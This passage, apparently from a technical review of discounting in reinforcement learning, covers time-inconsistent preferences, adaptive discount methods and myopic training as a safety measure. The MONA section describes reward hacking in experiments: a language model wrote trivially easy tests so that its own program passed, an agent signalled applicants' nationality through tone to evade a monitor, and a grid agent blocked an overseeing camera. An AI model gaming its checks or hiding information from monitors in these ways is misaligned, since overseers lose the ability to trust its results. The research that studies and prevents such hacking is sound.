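The agent initially plans to wait for the large reward, but switches to the small one when it is two steps from it. Neither discount factor alone would cause this reversal, since the agent would always prefer the small reward at γ = 0.9 and the large one at γ = 0.999. The reversal occurs because the small reward's value at γ = 0.9 rises from 0.349 to 1 as the agent approaches it, while the values at γ = 0.999 barely change. If the same reward had the higher value under both discount factors, it would also have the higher average value, so a reversal requires the two discount factors to give different rankings.

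A hyperbolic agent, with weights 1/(1 + kt), behaves similarly. It takes the small reward on reaching it if k is above 1/90, but from 90 or more steps away it prefers the large reward for any k.

### What the agent expects its later self to do

An inconsistent agent's behaviour also depends on whether it foresees its own reversals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) distinguishes naive agents, which wrongly expect to follow their current plan, from sophisticated agents, which predict their later choices correctly. In its example, a naive agent heading for a vegetarian café takes a route past a donut store and stops there instead, because it did not foresee how tempting the store would be up close.

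Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a naive agent never receives any reward. The agent counts rewards only over the next two steps and can leave a path at any time for a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step, leaving one step later gives a larger reward that is still within the agent's horizon, so it always plans to leave at the next step and never does.

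For a sophisticated agent, Lattimore and Hutter model each time step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action and judges the outcome by that step's own weights. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player would want to abandon on its turn, given what the later players will do. They prove that at least one exists under their assumptions, but there may be several. On the path above there are two, one that leaves at odd-numbered steps and one that leaves at even-numbered steps. The first player would prefer the even-numbered one, since it yields 2/3 instead of 1/2, but in general the theory does not determine which equilibrium the players should choose. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent discounting.

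A sophisticated agent may also give up some reward to restrict its later choices. Suppose the two-discount agent can permanently lock away the small reward ten steps before reaching it. Locking it leaves only the large reward, worth 0.905. How the agent values leaving the small reward unlocked depends on how it learns.

| Expected behaviour if the small reward stays available | Value | Decision about the lock |
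|---|---|---|
| Waits, as planned (naive) | 0.905 | Indifferent |
| Takes the small reward (sophisticated) | 0.669 | Uses it |
| Each discount factor's own best choice | 1.079 | Refuses it |

The bottom row is the overestimate from training the heads with standard Q-learning. It would lead the agent to give up as much as 0.174 to keep a temptation that will defeat its plan. The critics in Samiei and colleagues' method instead evaluate the policy that the combined agent follows. If such learning settles on a policy that is best at every state by the agent's mixed values, that policy is, by definition, a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The choice of learning target therefore affects whether a mixed agent anticipates its own reversals, even though nobody chose the target for that purpose. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) deliberately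 seeks this kind of equilibrium.

### Which methods can reverse

The next table shows when an agent's trade-off between sooner and later rewards can change under each method.

| Method | Within an episode | Between episodes | Between stages of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average of discounts (Hyper-Rainbow) | Yes | No | No |
| One discount per episode (Agent57, MEME) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed discount for each state (AdaGamma, once trained) | No | No | Only while the discounts are still being learned |
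| Weights that depend on the state (Samiei and colleagues, Q(γ_H)) | Yes | No, once trained | Yes |
| Schedule, with training in episodes | Rarely | Slightly | Yes |
| Schedule, in one unbroken life | Yes | No separate episodes | Yes |

Agent57 can discount future rewards more heavily in one episode than in the next, but it keeps the same γ throughout each episode. Its returns also stop at the end of the episode, so it has no plans for later episodes that a change in γ could overturn. That would no longer be true if its choices in one episode affected the next, for instance if it could save resources.

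Giving each state its own discount does not cause preference reversals. The agent that Wang and colleagues trained passes through the same states on its way to a fork in the path, whichever branch it will take. The discounts of those states multiply the values of both branches by the same factor, so they cannot change which is higher.

Weighting several critics by state does not guarantee consistent choices over time, since the mixture can change as the agent moves, and even a constant mixture can produce preference reversals. Samiei and colleagues train their gating network with a loss that favours consistency. If its expected error reached zero everywhere, the combined values would obey the Bellman equation with γ = 1 and the agent would have no reason to reverse its choices, but in practice the errors persist. Albelaihi and Altahhan's agent sets its weights by its confidence, which need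 not change as consistency requires.

A schedule that raises γ causes the opposite reversal to hyperbolic discounting. An agent with γ = 0.97 plans to take the smaller reward, but passes it up if γ has risen above 0.9923 by the time it gets there. This would be rare with François-Lavet and colleagues' schedule, because γ changes only once every 250,000 steps and most plans end long before that. With BBF's schedule, the horizon grows tenfold over 10,000 updates, which is 1,250 steps or 83 seconds of play, so the change can happen within a single game. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss from later changes of plan, measured by the agent's original weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its discounting, so small changes do little harm, although many can add up.

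Raising γ on a schedule makes an agent's plans inconsistent over time because each update treats the current γ as permanent. An agent that knew the schedule could multiply together the discounts for each future step. It would then account for becoming more patient, and could make plans that it would still follow later.

After training, a schedule or meta-gradient no longer changes γ, so the agent is left with a single fixed value. Only agents that still combine several discount factors when they choose an action can keep reversing their preferences after deployment.

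### Surviving as evidence that the risk is low

Sozou's argument justifies hyperbolic discounting for an agent that faces an unknown but constant risk of dying, but it is less clear that it also justifies reversing an earlier choice. Fedus and colleagues describe a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million, but would wait the extra day if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. These two answers, given on the same day, are consistent. A reversal happens only if the person who planned to wait takes the $1 million when day 365 arrives.

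An agent that reasons correctly about risk would not do that. If its chance of surviving t steps is S(t) = 1/(1 + kt), then after surviving t steps its chance of surviving s more is

S(t + s)/S(t) = (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + s)) = 1/(1 + k′s), where k′ = k/(1 + kt).

The new curve is still hyperbolic but flatter, so an agent that restarts the original curve at every step ignores what it has learned by surviving. With k = 0.012, the agent in the corridor initially values the small reward at 0.893 and the large one at 0.909.

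| At the small reward | k | Small reward | Large reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After restarting the curve | 0.012 | 1 | 0.962 | Small |
| After updating on survival | 0.0107 | 1 | 1.018 | Large |

Sozou's argument justifies a hyperbolic discount curve, but not abandoning an earlier plan. If the risk were drawn afresh at every step instead of once, the agent would learn nothing about future risk by surviving, but its chance of surviving would fall by the same factor each step, so its discounting should be exponential. Neither case justifies restarting the hyperbola at every step.

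Fedus and colleagues draw the risk once per episode, so in a task with several decisions their agent should update its estimate of that risk as it goes. The difference does not appear in Pathworld because the agent makes only one decision there. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) include the update in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. Their value function depends on elapsed time as well as the state, and weights a reward at time τ by S(τ)/S(t), the chance of surviving to τ given survival to t. They point out that Fedus and colleagues' policy does not change with time.

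### Weights that change with elapsed time

The same correction works for an agent with several heads. At each step, the program multiplies each head's weight by that head's discount factor and rescales the weights to sum to 1. After ten steps, equal weights on γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999 become 0.26 and 0.74. The large reward is then worth 1.352 when the small one is available immediately, so the agent keeps its plan. If the two discount factors stand for two possible levels of risk, this reweighting is Bayes' rule, and an agent that has survived ten steps should give more weight to the lower risk.

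Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use these weights in a deep agent. They call the fixed average of Fedus and colleagues "theoretically incoherent" because it optimises an objective that resets at every step. Their agent instead follows the preferences set at the start of the episode. It can also account for risk, which is the spread of possible returns, in addition to the average return.

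Hyperbolic agents with and without the changing weights each trained on 50 Atari games, for 40 million frames with three seeds per game. The agent with changing weights, which makes consistent choices over time, scored higher on 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent and a mean of 40 per cent. Giving the inconsistent agent the elapsed time did not close the gap, so access to that information cannot explain it.

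Consistency may not be the whole explanation, because the changing weights also lengthen the agent's horizon during a game. In the two-discount example, the head with γ = 0.999 has more than 99 per cent of the weight after 50 steps, or just over three seconds of play. Atari scores are undiscounted, so using the longest available horizon for most of a game could raise them even if reversals never lowered the other agent's score. The clock test does not separate these explanations, because the inconsistent agent kept its shorter horizons.

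### Whether inconsistency is a fault

The argument for calling inconsistency a fault is that it can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that adds up two objectives, play and work. Play gives 0.5 a day, discounted at 0.5, and work gives 0.3 a day, discounted at 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but it faces the same calculation every day and so plays forever, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis proves that, under standard axioms of rational choice, no fixed weighting can avoid this problem for all objectives with different discount factors. Multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step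 avoids it, as with the heads above.

An earlier paper sets out which kinds of discounting a rational agent could have. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from seven axioms, one of which is dynamic consistency: today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's. From these he derives a generalised Bellman equation,

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)E[U(s′)],

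where U is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The discount Γ may vary with state and action, and can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. The axioms thus leave room for AdaGamma's state-dependent discounts but rule out a fixed average of different ones. They cannot show that inconsistency is irrational, since consistency is one of the assumptions.

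*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that exponential discounting became standard because it was tractable, and that Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were. Pitis's 2023 paper also acknowledges a drawback of consistency, that the preferences of the first moment govern all later ones. This works poorly if an agent serves people whose preferences change, or several generations of people. As a compromise, the paper proposes gradually forgetting the old weights, which gives up a little consistency to let later preferences count.

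The best policy for an inconsistent agent may not even be clear. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. It then values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1 and goes home. Whether exercising is the best policy depends on whether it is judged by the agent's preferences before or after buying the membership.

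The question is simpler for designers who know what trade-off they want. If they want the highest score, the two-discount agent is wrong to take the small reward, whether or not it planned to. The reversal also makes the agent's behavior easy to misjudge, because someone who tests it ten steps ahead would conclude that it is patient, even though it takes the small reward on reaching it.

### Reversals in experiments

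No published experiment seems to have recorded a deep reinforcement-learning agent reversing a plan in this way. Moghimi and colleagues do report "preference reversals" in a simulated investment task, where an agent can pay for one goal halfway through and another at the end. When the later goal was worth twice as much, hyperbolic agents were more likely than exponential ones to achieve the earlier goal. This is a difference between agents. Each agent follows the preferences it started with, and none abandons a plan.

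*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) simulates a person in a small grid world, computing hyperbolic values from exponential ones with the same integral as Fedus and colleagues. The simulated person follows a time-inconsistent route when the hyperbolic discount rate k is 2 or higher, and a route that matches the best undiscounted plan when k is 0.5 or lower.

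Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, recorded an agent's plans as well as its actions. The agent knew its environment and planned by searching ten steps ahead, without a neural network. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or walk towards a reward of 1,000, which took six steps in a row. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1.8, it planned at each of 200 steps to take the 4 once more and then start walking. It never started walking, and collected 792 points instead of the 33,000 available.

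Exponential discounting and the other ten hyperbolic settings produced no broken plans. A curve that makes the agent more patient with age also produced none, although that agent took the small reward for about 100 steps before it began collecting the large one. This fits the theory that choices stay consistent when changes in patience are planned.

The value of k is doubtful, though. Under the paper's formula, walking at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 5 × 1.8) = 100 and walking one step later is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 6 × 1.8) ≈ 89, so the agent should not have delayed. Agents with a higher k were also more patient, the opposite of what the formula implies, so the program probably used a different curve. The recorded plans still show an agent procrastinating indefinitely, but they don't show how steeply it was discounting.

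A similar test would be possible with Hyper-Rainbow. An experimenter could place a small reward before one twice as large and compare the agent's combined values for the two at several distances. If the largest discount factor is 0.99, as Multi-Rainbow's settings suggest, every head values the smaller reward more once the gap between the rewards reaches 69 steps, so no reversal can occur. With a shorter gap, the heads could rank the rewards differently. Offering the agent a way to lock in its choice well before the small reward would then show whether it anticipates that its preference will reverse.

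## Short horizons used as a safety measure

Designers of most of the agents described so far use a low γ because learning is noisy, and would use a higher one if training allowed it. Some safety researchers want a short horizon for its own sake. With γ = 0, training gives an agent no incentive to make long plans, influence the situations it will face later, or set up rewards for later steps. These researchers intend the agent to be short-sighted, so an agent that behaves more patiently has failed even if it scores higher.

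### The argument for myopia

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it. Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, asks why learning would produce such an agent, and starts with supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. Suppose the network could make later questions much easier by answering the current one slightly wrong. The error raises the current loss, so the update weakens the parts of the network that caused it. Later updates strengthen whichever parts answer the easy questions well, which need not be the ones that made them easy. Demski compares parts that only answer the easy questions to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for the error, and eventually crowd it out.

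Reinforcement learning is designed to credit earlier actions for later rewards. Demski describes discounting as a soft boundary between episodes, since sufficiently distant rewards count so little that they might as well belong to another episode. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 puts a boundary after every step.

The main objection is that myopic training does not guarantee a myopic policy. The training updates depend on the agent's answers, and a network with long-term aims could give the same answers as a myopic one. Demski, who calls the whole argument a set of very rough intuitions, acknowledges this possibility. *Open Problems in Myopia* adds that a myopic agent might still serve the aims of its earlier versions if it concludes that doing so makes its own existence more likely. It also points out that an agent can be myopic about many different goals, so its safety depends on the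 goal.

The other objection is that short horizons reduce performance. A myopic agent passes up every later gain that requires a sacrifice now, so designers who care about performance have a reason to choose a more far-sighted agent. Any automatic process that selects agents by performance would also tend to favor far-sighted ones.

### A game against one's previous move

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether γ = 0 is enough to keep an agent myopic. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot observe.

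| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return only if γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the long-run advantage of cooperating, so it failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

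Each learner used a policy gradient with γ = 0 to adjust a single weight, which set its probability of defecting. In some runs, the researchers added an outer loop of population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, this loop ranked the learners by their reward on the last step and replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, including their weights. It then randomly changed the learning rates but never changed γ.

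The learners almost never failed without the outer loop, but large populations often failed with it. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that larger populations and shorter intervals between copying led to more cooperation. They show these rates only as curves.

A supervised test gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers with mean zero, so the best guess for both was 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent kept guessing 0, but population-based training often produced learners that accepted a larger error now for a smaller one later.

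### How selection overrides γ

Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p at every step. Its previous move was then also cooperative with probability p, so its expected reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2,

which rises with p. The learner's own update takes the previous move as given. It sees only the cost, −p/2, and lowers p. The outer loop compares whole learners, each living with the results of its own earlier moves, and therefore favours a higher p. This is also why Demski's argument fails here. Copying a learner preserves the behaviour that paid the cost along with the behaviour that benefited.

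Krueger and colleagues expected the outer loop to reward cooperation when it judged learners over several steps. It did so even when it judged them over a single step (T = 1). They explain this with an example of five learners that always cooperate until one, A, switches to defecting. The learners do not update themselves, and after each round the best one replaces the worst. They describe the first two rounds, and the later ones follow from the same rules.

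| Round | A | B | Other three | Change after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | B becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | None, as A copies B |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | None |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | B becomes a cooperator |

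Defection spreads to one more learner, but its advantage lasts only one round and the cooperators soon replace it. The example explains how cooperation persists but not how it starts, since a lone cooperator among defectors would get −1 in its first round and disappear. In the experiment, however, the learners began with random weights, so some cooperated often from the start.

Two control experiments separated these effects. When a second policy gradient replaced population-based training and maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was above 1. A longer evaluation span is therefore enough by itself to produce cooperation.

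The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with γ = 0 and 10 per cent random exploration, and 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. These agents averaged past rewards for each move without knowing the previous move. Whenever defecting looked better, an agent defected repeatedly until its rewards fell and it lowered its estimate for defecting again. The estimates for the two moves therefore stayed almost equal, at about −0.07. Agents learned to cooperate only from a specially chosen starting point, with one remembered bad outcome from defecting and a cooperative first state. From other starting points, they always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopia, even when nothing selects among learners.

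A meta-gradient, by contrast, acts on γ itself. With an outer discount γ′ of 1, it would raise γ in this game until the learner began to cooperate, and an engineer could see the change in the training log. Population-based training produced cooperation even though the logged γ would have stayed at 0. Checking γ would not reveal this gap between the discount factor and the learner's behavior. The gap is not drift, since no discount factor changed or mixed with another.

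### Swapping the environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. If the previous occupant cooperated with probability q, the learner's expected reward becomes q − p/2 − 1/2, which falls as its own probability of cooperating, p, rises. Selection and the learner's own updates then both favour defecting, which in effect brings back Demski's parasites.

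Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time. Cooperation remained higher only in small populations with frequent copying, occurring up to 20 per cent of the time with 10 learners and T = 1, possibly because a small population soon fills with copies of the same learner, so a cooperator often inherits an environment from its own copy.

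The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, where a program recommended articles to 10 types of user. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. In the simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations tended to leave. The outer loop compared 20 recommenders every 10 steps and copied the most accurate.

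Over 20 trials, training with the outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. Part of the extra change could reflect better predictions, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop still caused more change above 60 per cent accuracy, but less below it. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. The copies of the environment had developed different audiences, so a recommender suited to one could be wrong for the next. Swapping therefore needs environments that stay similar, which is hard to arrange when they are made up of people.

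### Foresight from an overseer

An agent with γ = 0 is of little use for tasks that need planning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to restore foresight without restoring the incentive for long plans. They want to prevent reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, especially when the hack takes several steps. For example, an agent might first weaken a test that it must pass later.

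MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to give this approval without seeing what the action leads to. In an ordinary Bellman target, r + γV(s′), the agent learns the second term from later rewards. In MONA, the overseer's judgement takes its place.

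A MONA agent can therefore act patiently. In the earlier choice between rewards of 1 and 2, it would walk to the larger, later one if the overseer approved of each step on the way. Designers who set its training discount to 0 are trusting the overseer's foresight rather than the agent's, and may still be willing to wait for rewards. If the approval equals the value of the best possible policy, perfect optimisation finds that policy. If it equals the value of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

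Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 updates, ordinary training produced tests that were too easy. For a sorting problem, the model wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. MONA rewarded the test-writing step only for the quality of the tests, so the model earned no extra reward for making them easy. Over ten runs of each method, MONA's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

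In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

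MONA reached roughly that score, while ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinary agent had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The monitor gave both methods penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score and left MONA's unaffected.

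The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did the intended task. With noisy approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even when the noise was heavy, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

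### What the short horizon costs

By design, MONA gives up effective plans that the overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts later called the move brilliant, but they first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because MONA loses such plans, and because developers can still detect most reward hacking, the researchers do not recommend it for current systems.

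MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

The protection depends on the overseer not basing approval on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the copy's decision. If the overseer instead watched the real episode to its end and approved each step according to the final reward, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

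*MONA* also considers a compromise that counts rewards from the next M steps in full and ignores later ones. Unlike a low γ, this guarantees that rewards beyond the limit have no influence. But a window that moves forward with the agent is one of the time-inconsistent schemes that Lattimore and Hutter describe, so the agent may abandon its plans. A longer window can also lower the return. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91, and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A short window can still allow long hacks, since an agent may complete the first steps by accident and then find the rest within its horizon.

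Farquhar and colleagues repeat the objection that training and policy can differ. MONA removes an incentive, but a model may have acquired other aims elsewhere in its training. They cite a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo that questions myopic training on similar grounds. But they found that MONA can remove a hack as well as prevent one. When they started the Camera Dropbox agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, it unlearned the hack.

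There is still little independent evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and studies learned approval, a step towards settings where nobody can write the approval by hand. It treats dependence on outcomes as the main open problem. It uses only the grid, so it does not test whether the results for language models hold up.

### Discounting in language-model training

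Reinforcement learning usually treats each token a language model writes as an action, and the reward often comes only when the response is complete. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away would lose nearly all its weight, so developers usually set γ to 1 within a response. Group relative policy optimization, a common method for training models to reason, has no explicit discount in its standard form. It scores several complete responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how that response's score compares with the others.

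The horizon depends on where the episode ends as well as on γ, so it can be short even when γ is 1. If people rate each chatbot reply separately, training is myopic across replies even with a γ of 1 within each. If a model works through a task in many turns and the final result determines the credit for all of them, the horizon is the whole task. MONA's language-model experiments cut the episode between two responses of up to 4,096 tokens each.

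No widely used recipe for language models appears to anneal or learn γ. AMFT comes closest, but its meta-gradient does not adjust γ. Much of the reason for adapting γ on Atari also doesn't apply to group relative policy optimization, because a low γ limited the errors that a critic passes from state to state, and this method has no critic. The Atari results therefore provide little evidence about how models trained this way weigh future rewards, although they could matter for language models trained with a critic over very long tasks.

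Adapting γ would also change what a language model learns to do. Suppose a short answer of 200 tokens is correct 40 per cent of the time and a careful one of 1,000 tokens is correct 80 per cent of the time. At γ = 1, the careful answer has twice the expected return of the short one. At γ = 0.999, the short answer has an expected return of 0.33 and the careful one 0.29. A program that lowered γ to make learning easier would therefore also teach the model to answer too soon.

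Krueger and colleagues' result applies more directly, because it does not depend on γ. A developer might train a chatbot on one reply at a time, then repeatedly keep whichever version brings users back most often over weeks of use. This selection could favour replies that make users return, even though no training update rewarded that effect.

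## The argument that time preference drifts, premise by premise

An adaptive method gives an agent an unintended time preference only if several things are true at once. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The designers' discount factor expresses a trade-off between sooner and later rewards that they want the agent to keep.
2. The method adjusts γ by a selection criterion that differs from that trade-off.
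3. The trained agent's choices follow its training discount.
4. The designers do not notice the change, or do not correct it.

This reconstruction combines claims that researchers have made separately. Pitis, who derives discounting from the preferences of an agent's designer, comes closest to defending the idea that a discount expresses what designers want. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues against that idea for tasks that never end. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that a policy follows its training discount exactly. None of these researchers studies a program that changes γ during training, so applying their arguments to drift is an extra step.

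### Whether the discount was ever a preference

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) distinguishes two uses of γ. It can represent how much a decision-maker prefers current rewards to later ones, or engineers can introduce it artificially, for instance to limit variance or make an algorithm converge. Most Atari agents use γ in the second way. Their designers want high scores, so a program that raises γ from 0.99 to 0.997 does not override any preference the designers hold.

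For tasks that never end, such as routing internet packets, Naik and colleagues go further. A neural network cannot represent every policy, so the agent has to settle for the best one it can represent. But one policy may have higher discounted values in some states and lower values in others, which leaves no clear best. Averaging the values over the states that each policy visits would produce a ranking, but then

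Σ d(s)V(s) = r̄/(1−γ),

where d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s and r̄ is its average reward per step. The policy with the highest r̄ comes first at every γ below 1, so γ can't express a preference between policies.

Naik and colleagues also explain why γ still matters. Common algorithms such as Q-learning pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, rather than maximising this average. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. If both routes take equally long to return to the choice, the second earns twice as much per step. But the agent takes the first whenever 2γ⁵ is below 1, which happens when γ is below about 0.87. The agent's choices therefore depend on γ, even though an engineer may regard it as a mere setting.

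The premise requires only that designers have some trade-off between sooner and later rewards in mind, even if they didn't choose a γ of 0.99 to express a preference. Drift is then a departure from that trade-off, whatever γ they started with.

Their trade-off may not fit any single γ. Pitis imagines an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down from one path to another but not climb back up. The designer assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to the middle one and 50 to the high one, and further utilities to plans that include jumps. These utilities don't look irrational, but a conventional agent with γ = 0.9, given rewards that match the utilities of the high path and the jumping plans, values the low path at −30 and the middle path at −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs at every γ below 1. Pitis also proves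 that some fixed γ can reproduce the value of the best policy, so the errors are in the values of inferior policies and would matter to an agent that never finds the best one.

Designers can also want to keep a low γ for reasons unrelated to patience. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), agents trace nerve fibres through brain scans, and a hyperparameter search selected a γ between 0.5 and 0.85 for most of them, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. One suggested benefit is protection against reward hacking. An agent can collect extra reward by looping inside the white matter instead of reaching the grey matter, but looping brings a temporary loss that may deter an agent with a low γ. If this is right, a program that raised γ would remove the protection.

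### Criteria that may or may not match the intention

The adaptive methods differ widely in what decides γ.

| Method | What decides γ or the mixture | Time preference in the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | The engineer's plan | The chosen final γ |
| Meta-gradient | Return after an update | The outer discount γ′ |
| Squared temporal-difference error | Ease of prediction | None, but a low γ does best |
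| AdaGamma | Agreement with a longer return | A reference discount, which may move |
| Agent57 and MEME | Points per episode | γ = 1 |
| Samiei and colleagues' gate | Error in an undiscounted equation | γ = 1 |
| Q(γ_H) | Confidence about the best action | None |

If the designers want the highest score, the premise is false for Agent57's undiscounted criterion, because that criterion matches their intention exactly. The premise is clearly true for the squared temporal-difference error.

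A fixed outer criterion also expresses the designers' intent, and may do so better than the hand-set γ. Suppose the designers want the highest total reward, so they set γ′ to 1 and start the training discount at 0.99 only for stability. If the program then raises γ to 0.998, the agent takes the larger reward in the choice between 1 and 2. Adaptation has brought the agent's revealed time preference closer to the one the designers intended.

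But engineers often choose the outer criterion for convenience too, as Xu and colleagues did when they set γ′ to the discount that worked best for training an ordinary agent in a search. The implemented criterion can also differ from the stated one, for instance when the outer objective uses a critic trained with a different discount.

But a hand-set γ usually comes from a selection process too. The tractography search included values as low as 0.5. An earlier study of the same task tried nothing below 0.85 and suggested that higher discounts generally did better. The studies also used different search methods, which may contribute to the contrast, but the earlier search could not have selected a value below 0.85. Comparing an adaptive agent with a fixed one therefore often means comparing two discounts that were produced by selection and that nobody intended.

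### How far γ can move without changing the policy

Even a large change in γ may not change the agent's best policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) recounts that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, and a single policy is best across each segment. The last segment begins at the Blackwell discount factor.

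The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can be equal at only finitely many γ unless they are equal everywhere. There are finitely many policies to compare, so there is a last γ at which any ranking changes.

The Blackwell threshold is the strongest reason to doubt that the agent's choices follow its training discount. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the threshold to sets of finite-length reasoning problems. Each problem has its own threshold, and for any γ between the largest threshold and 1, the best policies for the whole set are also best without discounting.

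To rely on this, an engineer has to know the threshold. Naik and colleagues point out that it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows in advance. It can also be extremely close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study two-player games, which include single-agent problems as a special case. They cite hard examples with random transitions in which the effective horizon at the threshold grows roughly like 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. At that rate, the horizon is about a thousand steps for 30 states and about a billion for 90.

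Below the threshold, the optimal policy can switch back and forth as γ changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik compare an immediate reward of 1 with a reward of 6 one step later, followed by a loss of 8 one step after that. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.4 would therefore change the agent's choice, but lowering it to 0.2 would not. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that a problem with only two policies can have any even number of switching points, placed anywhere between 0 and 1.

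### WindyCliff

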